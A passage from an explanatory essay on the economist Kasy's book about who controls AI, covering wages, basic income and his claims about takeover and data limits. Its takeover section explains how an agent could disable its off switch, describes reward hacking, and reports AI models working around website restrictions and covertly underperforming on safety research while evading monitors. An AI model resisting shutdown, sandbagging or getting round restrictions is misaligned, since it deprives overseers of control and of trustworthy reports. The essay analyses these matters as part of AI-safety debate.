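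The technology also limits local control. A school that uses a chatbot can write instructions for it, but under OpenAI's Spec those instructions apply only within boundaries that OpenAI sets. The school board also didn't choose the training data or the ratings. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". A school board with a subscription can arguably do all three, but it has no vote on the Spec. To get one, schools would need a body that could bind OpenAI, and Kasy's local examples don't include such a body.

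### Productivity, wages and the right to say no

Kasy's idea of co-determination is most concrete in the workplace. On the podcast he imagined a worker and ten colleagues deciding whether AI should automate their jobs or make them more interesting and productive. Their choice matters because a technology can raise output while lowering what one more worker adds to it, thereby lowering wages, a point on which Kasy agreed with Acemoglu.

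Suppose a warehouse has ten packers and earns £2 on each parcel. It can keep its old equipment, buy a machine that does most of the packing, or buy a tool that helps the packers work faster. The numbers are invented and exclude the cost of the machines.

| Equipment | Parcels a day, 9 packers | Parcels a day, 10 packers | Average per packer | Added by the tenth | Daily wage | Left for the owner |
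|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 910 | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | £180 | £200 |
| Packing machine | 1,440 | 1,500 | 150 | 60 | £120 | £1,800 |
| Helping tool | 1,290 | 1,400 | 140 | 110 | £220 | £600 |

With the packing machine, average output rises by half, but the tenth packer now adds only 60 parcels instead of 90. If other warehouses do the same, the wage falls from £180 to £120. In his slides, Kasy calls this "growth without shared prosperity". An owner who decides alone will choose the packing machine, while the packers would choose the helping tool. In the book's introduction, he concludes that growth with shared prosperity is much more likely if workers have a say in what workplace AI is for.

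In the same example, the packers' choice could cost £200 a day, because the packing machine brings in £3,000 and the helping tool £2,800. If the owner bought the machine and still paid each packer £220, the packers would earn as much as with the tool and the owner would keep £800 instead of £600. So redistribution could be financially better than a veto. But the packers might still prefer the tool because the work is more interesting, and without some power over the decision they can't make the owner share.

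Kasy's research on basic income and job guarantees is relevant to that power. On the podcast, he described both as unconditional outside options, which help people during a strike and also in life outside work. Someone who can fall back on a decent life can leave an abusive partner or stand up to an official who misuses their authority, and may be treated better even if they never use the option. An income is enough for many people, but a job guarantee also provides self-respect, social contact and a sense of purpose. He thinks these benefits matter most for people who suffer social exclusion.

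He also prefers a basic income to the American practice of topping up low wages through the tax system. Such subsidies encourage people to take badly paid work, which pushes wages down, so part of the money ends up with employers. They may also lead people to take paid work when they have better reasons to be at home. A basic income leaves that choice to them because it doesn't depend on having a job.

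Technology executives sometimes propose a basic income too. Kasy described their version as a fantasy in which clever people replace everyone else with robots and then prevent a revolution by handing out a little money. He called it "delusional hubris" because it treats mass unemployment as inevitable. He also opposes cash payments that replace public health care or education. His version differs from the executives' mainly in purpose and size, since a payment too small to live on keeps people quiet without enabling them to refuse anything. Even a generous basic income gives nobody a way to opt out of a police algorithm, so it can only supplement Kasy's other proposals.

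### Autor on the remedy

In the review discussed above, David Autor accepts most of this. He agrees that individual property rights over data cannot prevent the concentration of control, and that collective governance is necessary. He writes that a person's own record is nearly redundant for predicting that person, so withholding it hardly matters. He also thinks Kasy's prescriptions follow naturally from the analysis, and that random selection and liquid democracy stand out among them.

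His reservation is political. He warns that many readers will be uncomfortable with the prescriptions, and that appeals to representative democracy may meet with "derisive eyerolls" given the state of Western democracies, especially one large one. He doesn't say that he shares this reaction, and he points out that Kasy has more in mind than elections. Kasy agrees that a national ballot every four years is not enough. His examples of schools and workplaces address the concerns of readers who distrust national politicians, and a firm or a city could try an assembly without waiting for a national government. But elected politicians would have to pass legislation to make every company disclose its objectives or obey an assembly.

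## Two disputed claims: that AI will not take over, and that data limits its progress

Most of Kasy's proposals would make sense whether or not AI could escape human control, and whether or not its progress slowed. But he has also said that he doesn't expect AI to take over, and that a shortage of data limits how much further it can improve. Both claims have become harder to defend since he made them.

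### Does picking the number keep people in control?

The Stone Center interviewer mentioned alarming stories about AI that controls us, "possibly, to make paperclips", and asked whether there was any chance of something like HAL in *2001* or Skynet in *The Terminator*. Kasy said he didn't think so, because that isn't how the technology works. His answer amounts to this argument:

1. Every AI system tries to make some number as large or as small as possible.
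2. A human picks the number.
3. A system that pursues a number picked by a human stays under human control.
4. So AI will not take over by itself.

Kasy's conclusion doesn't follow without the third step, which he never states. In the well-known paperclip thought experiment, somebody asks a very capable machine to make as many paper clips as possible, and it uses up everything within reach, including people, to make them. A human chooses what the machine maximizes in that story too, so Kasy can't refute it by pointing out that humans make this choice.

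His own technical writing helps to explain how a machine could come to do things nobody asked for. In the 2024 version of *The Political Economy of AI*, Kasy describes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Most moves in chess earn no reward, since the reward comes with winning. A program therefore rates a move by adding the reward it brings now to the reward it can expect later:

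Q(Xᵢ, Wᵢ) = E[Yᵢ + Q(Xᵢ₊₁, Wᵢ₊₁) | Xᵢ, Wᵢ]

Here Xᵢ is the current position, Wᵢ the move, Yᵢ the immediate reward and Q the program's estimate of the total reward. The designer picks Y, but the program determines which intermediate moves are useful.

People who worry about a takeover apply the same reasoning to the off switch. Suppose an agent earns one point for each day it works, for up to 100 days, and each evening its owner has a 10 per cent chance of switching it off for good. It can expect to earn about 10 points. If it spends the first day disabling the switch, it earns nothing that day and 99 points afterwards. A system that really maximised its points would therefore disable the switch, even though doing so earns no points in itself. The designer could deduct points for touching the switch, but would then have to think of every other way the system could stay on.

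Kasy accepts that a slightly wrong objective can be dangerous. In his slides, he likens it to teaching to the test and writes that this danger "formalizes the man versus machine stories". He also compares designing a reward to designing an incentive contract. If a firm pays its salespeople only for sales, they may mislead customers, but the firm can rewrite the contract next year or dismiss them. The comparison is reassuring only if the owner of an AI system can also change its objective or switch it off, and people who argue that AI could take over doubt this.

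The agent with the off switch maximises its points perfectly. Real systems may not, but this creates a different problem. The textbook definition that Kasy quotes in the 2024 paper describes what a rational agent "should" do, whereas training searches for a network that scores well on the examples it gets. Engineers usually test the network on held-back examples of the same kind. Suppose a robot learns to leave mazes whose exit is always in the top right corner. It may have learned to look for exits or to head for the top right corner, and it would score the same either way. Only a maze with the exit somewhere else would reveal the difference. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, call this problem goal misgeneralisation. They call it reward hacking when a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose, as when a coding agent edits the tests instead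 of fixing the program.

Tao mentions both problems in his review of the book for the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, where he also raises the objection about hidden proxies. He argues that a machine's behaviour can become "a relatively autonomous source of risk". Publishing the whole network wouldn't remove this risk, because nobody can tell from millions or billions of parameters why the network made a decision.

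Two AI companies have since reported unintended conduct in their own models. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

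In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (November 2026) found that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items on coding tasks described as safety research, and about 16 per cent on matched tasks described as research into making models more capable. The model did not report the underperformance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

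People at both companies chose the training rewards and still got conduct they hadn't intended. This is evidence against Kasy's unstated assumption that picking the number is enough to stay in control. It isn't evidence of a takeover, since getting round a website's restrictions or quietly doing poor work falls far short of seizing power, and Anthropic could cut off the internet access when it wanted to. Kasy may well be right that no AI will take over, but he would need a different reason, such as a limit on what these systems can do or good grounds to think people will always be able to correct them.

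### Is takeover the wrong thing to worry about?

Kasy's strongest reply is that who sets AI's objectives matters more, and that takeover stories distract from this. He told the Stone Center that these stories hide the "Wizard of Oz behind the veil". He also fears a loss of control, but to other people rather than to AI. At the end of the policy brief, he warns of a future in which we are "ruled by AI systems acting in the interests of a small oligarchy".

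Autor makes the point most directly, writing that the question is whose values AI will pursue, not whether it will pursue human values. Even if engineers made every system do exactly what its owner intended, an insurer could still use one to refuse cover to former miners. The owner's power would grow, because the system would no longer make mistakes that hindered the owner.

But democratic control also depends on solving the technical problem. A citizens' assembly could agree on an excellent objective and then find that the system did something else. Kasy usually describes control as something that one group has and another lacks. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) disputes this assumption, arguing that several parties can lose control at the same time. It cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming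 interfaces, so a failure at one of them could affect many companies at once. Neither the owner nor the public would then gain control from the other.

Kasy can say that objectives matter more without saying that a takeover is impossible. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 5 per cent might still think the public pays too little attention to hiring algorithms. The difference matters for policy, because money spent on preventing a takeover is wasted if one is impossible. If a takeover is only less urgent, society should work on both problems, and the right balance depends on how likely a takeover is, how bad it would be and how much prevention would help. Kasy doesn't estimate any of these. Anyone who believed the 10 to 15 per cent chance of extinction mentioned in the publicity for his Berlin panel could hardly rank it below unfair hiring just because unfair hiring is already happening.

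Tao also describes a danger that could arise without a machine seizing power. Kasy assumes that people can deliberate well enough once they have a say. Tao thinks that generative AI may weaken that ability before they get that say, through persuasive text, synthetic media, personalised misinformation and artificial social interaction. If the members of an assembly each asked a chatbot to summarise the evidence, and all the summaries leaned the same way, the assembly could follow every democratic rule and never notice the slant. Tao concludes that people need to protect the conditions for democracy as well as gain control over AI.

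Kasy could answer that people are behind most propaganda, so this is another conflict between people. That is a good answer when a party pays for fake posts, but it doesn't cover chatbot bias that nobody chose. Tao argues from what such systems can do and doesn't measure the harm they have done, so the danger may turn out to be small. But it should concern Kasy more than most people, because his remedy relies on public deliberation.

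### How the data limit works

Kasy would have a better argument against a takeover if AI could not become capable enough to attempt one. In the brief, he argues that progress is running into limits and calls the availability of data the "most fundamental constraint", but he doesn't use these limits to argue against a takeover.

He relies on a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as its size and training data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this one in *Training compute-optimal large language models* (2022):

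L(N, D) = A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28 + L₀

L is the model's error in predicting the next word. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the amount of training text. A, B and L₀ are constants. The first term shrinks as a larger model captures more of the real patterns, and the second shrinks as more text makes the model less likely to fit coincidences. L₀ remains however much developers spend, because language is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can predict with certainty how a stranger will finish the sentence "My favourite colour is".

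Doubling the data multiplies the data term by 2^−0.28, or about 0.82, which cuts it by about 18 per cent. The other figures follow in the same way:

| Increase | Cut in the data term, if D grows | Cut in the model-size term, if N grows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18% | 21% |
| 10 times | 48% | 54% |
| 100 times | 72% | 79% |

A developer needs about twelve times as much text to halve the data term. The total error falls even more slowly, because L₀ doesn't change. For example, if L₀ is 1.70, the model-size term 0.06 and the data term 0.24, the total is 2.00. Doubling the data lowers it by 2 per cent, to about 1.96. Without more data, even an infinitely large model can't get the error below 1.94.

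Kasy thinks language models are close to that situation. Once developers have used the internet, all existing books and transcripts of YouTube videos, there isn't much text left to add. This is a factual claim separate from the formula, which treats data and model size in much the same way. Data becomes the tighter limit only if companies can keep buying computers but can't find more text worth learning from.

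The formula also gives the error in predicting words, not the rate of success at a task. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time finishes about 5 per cent of such jobs. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes about 37 per cent. Small reductions in error can therefore produce large gains in useful work, so diminishing returns in the formula need not mean diminishing returns for users.

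### What happened in 2026

In the brief, Kasy says companies were responding to the shortage of text by adding lower-quality text, paying people to annotate answers, training on mathematics and coding problems with known solutions, and using more computing power on each user's question. He thought these measures had brought "some improvements" but would not overcome the limit.

He allowed an exception for games such as chess and go. A program can play against itself, and the rules determine who won, so it can produce as much training data as its computers can handle. Mathematics and code are similar, because a model can attempt a proof or a program many times, and a proof checker or a set of tests can show which attempts worked. Somebody still has to supply worthwhile problems, and a faulty program can pass a poor test. But developers can get a great deal of new training material this way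 without anyone writing more text for the internet.

Mathematical results from 2026 suggest that the exception is large. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, the economist Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) described an "existential crisis" among mathematicians after AI tools settled the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and many other open questions. In the brief, Kasy calls the models produced by the first stage of training "essentially a compressed version of the entire internet", but that doesn't explain how a model could find a proof that nobody had written.

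Paid freelance work is harder to fit into the exception, because no program can reliably check whether a client would accept the result. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is judged at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent. Skills that models learn on checkable problems may carry over to other work, or other changes in training may have done more, and we can't determine which from the scores. The best model still fails on more than half of the projects. Kasy gave no figures or dates, so the index doesn't strictly contradict him, but few people who read the brief in January would have expected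 such a rise.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 OpenAI study that Kasy cites as an early and very influential scaling law, offers another explanation. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kasy had concluded from the scaling laws that no company could dominate the industry through clever algorithms alone. The two views are compatible, because Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But the constants in a scaling law describe particular training methods, and better methods can change them. Such methods relieve a shortage of data if they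 let a model learn more from the same text, but not if they only save computing power.

Kasy applied the same reasoning to other fields. In January he wrote that statistical learning had not yet produced safe self-driving cars, though he thought the billions of hours of footage collected by companies such as Tesla might eventually be enough. Waymo has since analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on 11 November California barred the cars from freeways, because several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars blocking traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, while its cars kept running on city streets, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far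 less than humans...* (November 2026). The safety record is evidence against Kasy's pessimism, but the freeway incidents fit his reasoning better, since police roadblocks are rare and a car probably has few examples to learn from.

In genomics, Kasy argues that reliable predictions would need data from more people than are alive, because most biological processes involve several genes and the environment. Humans have roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which makes about 200 million possible pairs and 1.3 trillion possible groups of three. Sequencing all eight billion people would not be enough if most of these combinations mattered, but much less data could be enough if only a few do. Laboratories can also produce new data by experiment. Jakob Uszkoreit, who was on a panel with Kasy in Berlin, runs a company whose success depends on getting enough data, and Berlin Review says it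 builds AI models to develop medicines based on genetic sequences.

Kasy's best example is macroeconomic forecasting. The United States went through the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis only once, and nobody can rerun it to see what else might have happened. So he still seems right that the potential of machine learning depends on how much data could become available relative to the difficulty of the problem. He was less successful at judging where new data could come from. Unless he identifies those sources in advance, he can explain any success afterwards by saying that there turned out to be enough data.

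There is no public sign that Kasy has revised either claim. According to Hauser, the German edition of his book still treats superintelligence and existential risk as mere stories. The announcement for the Berlin panel in December repeats his thesis about who controls the machines but doesn't mention his view that AI won't take over or his forecast about data.
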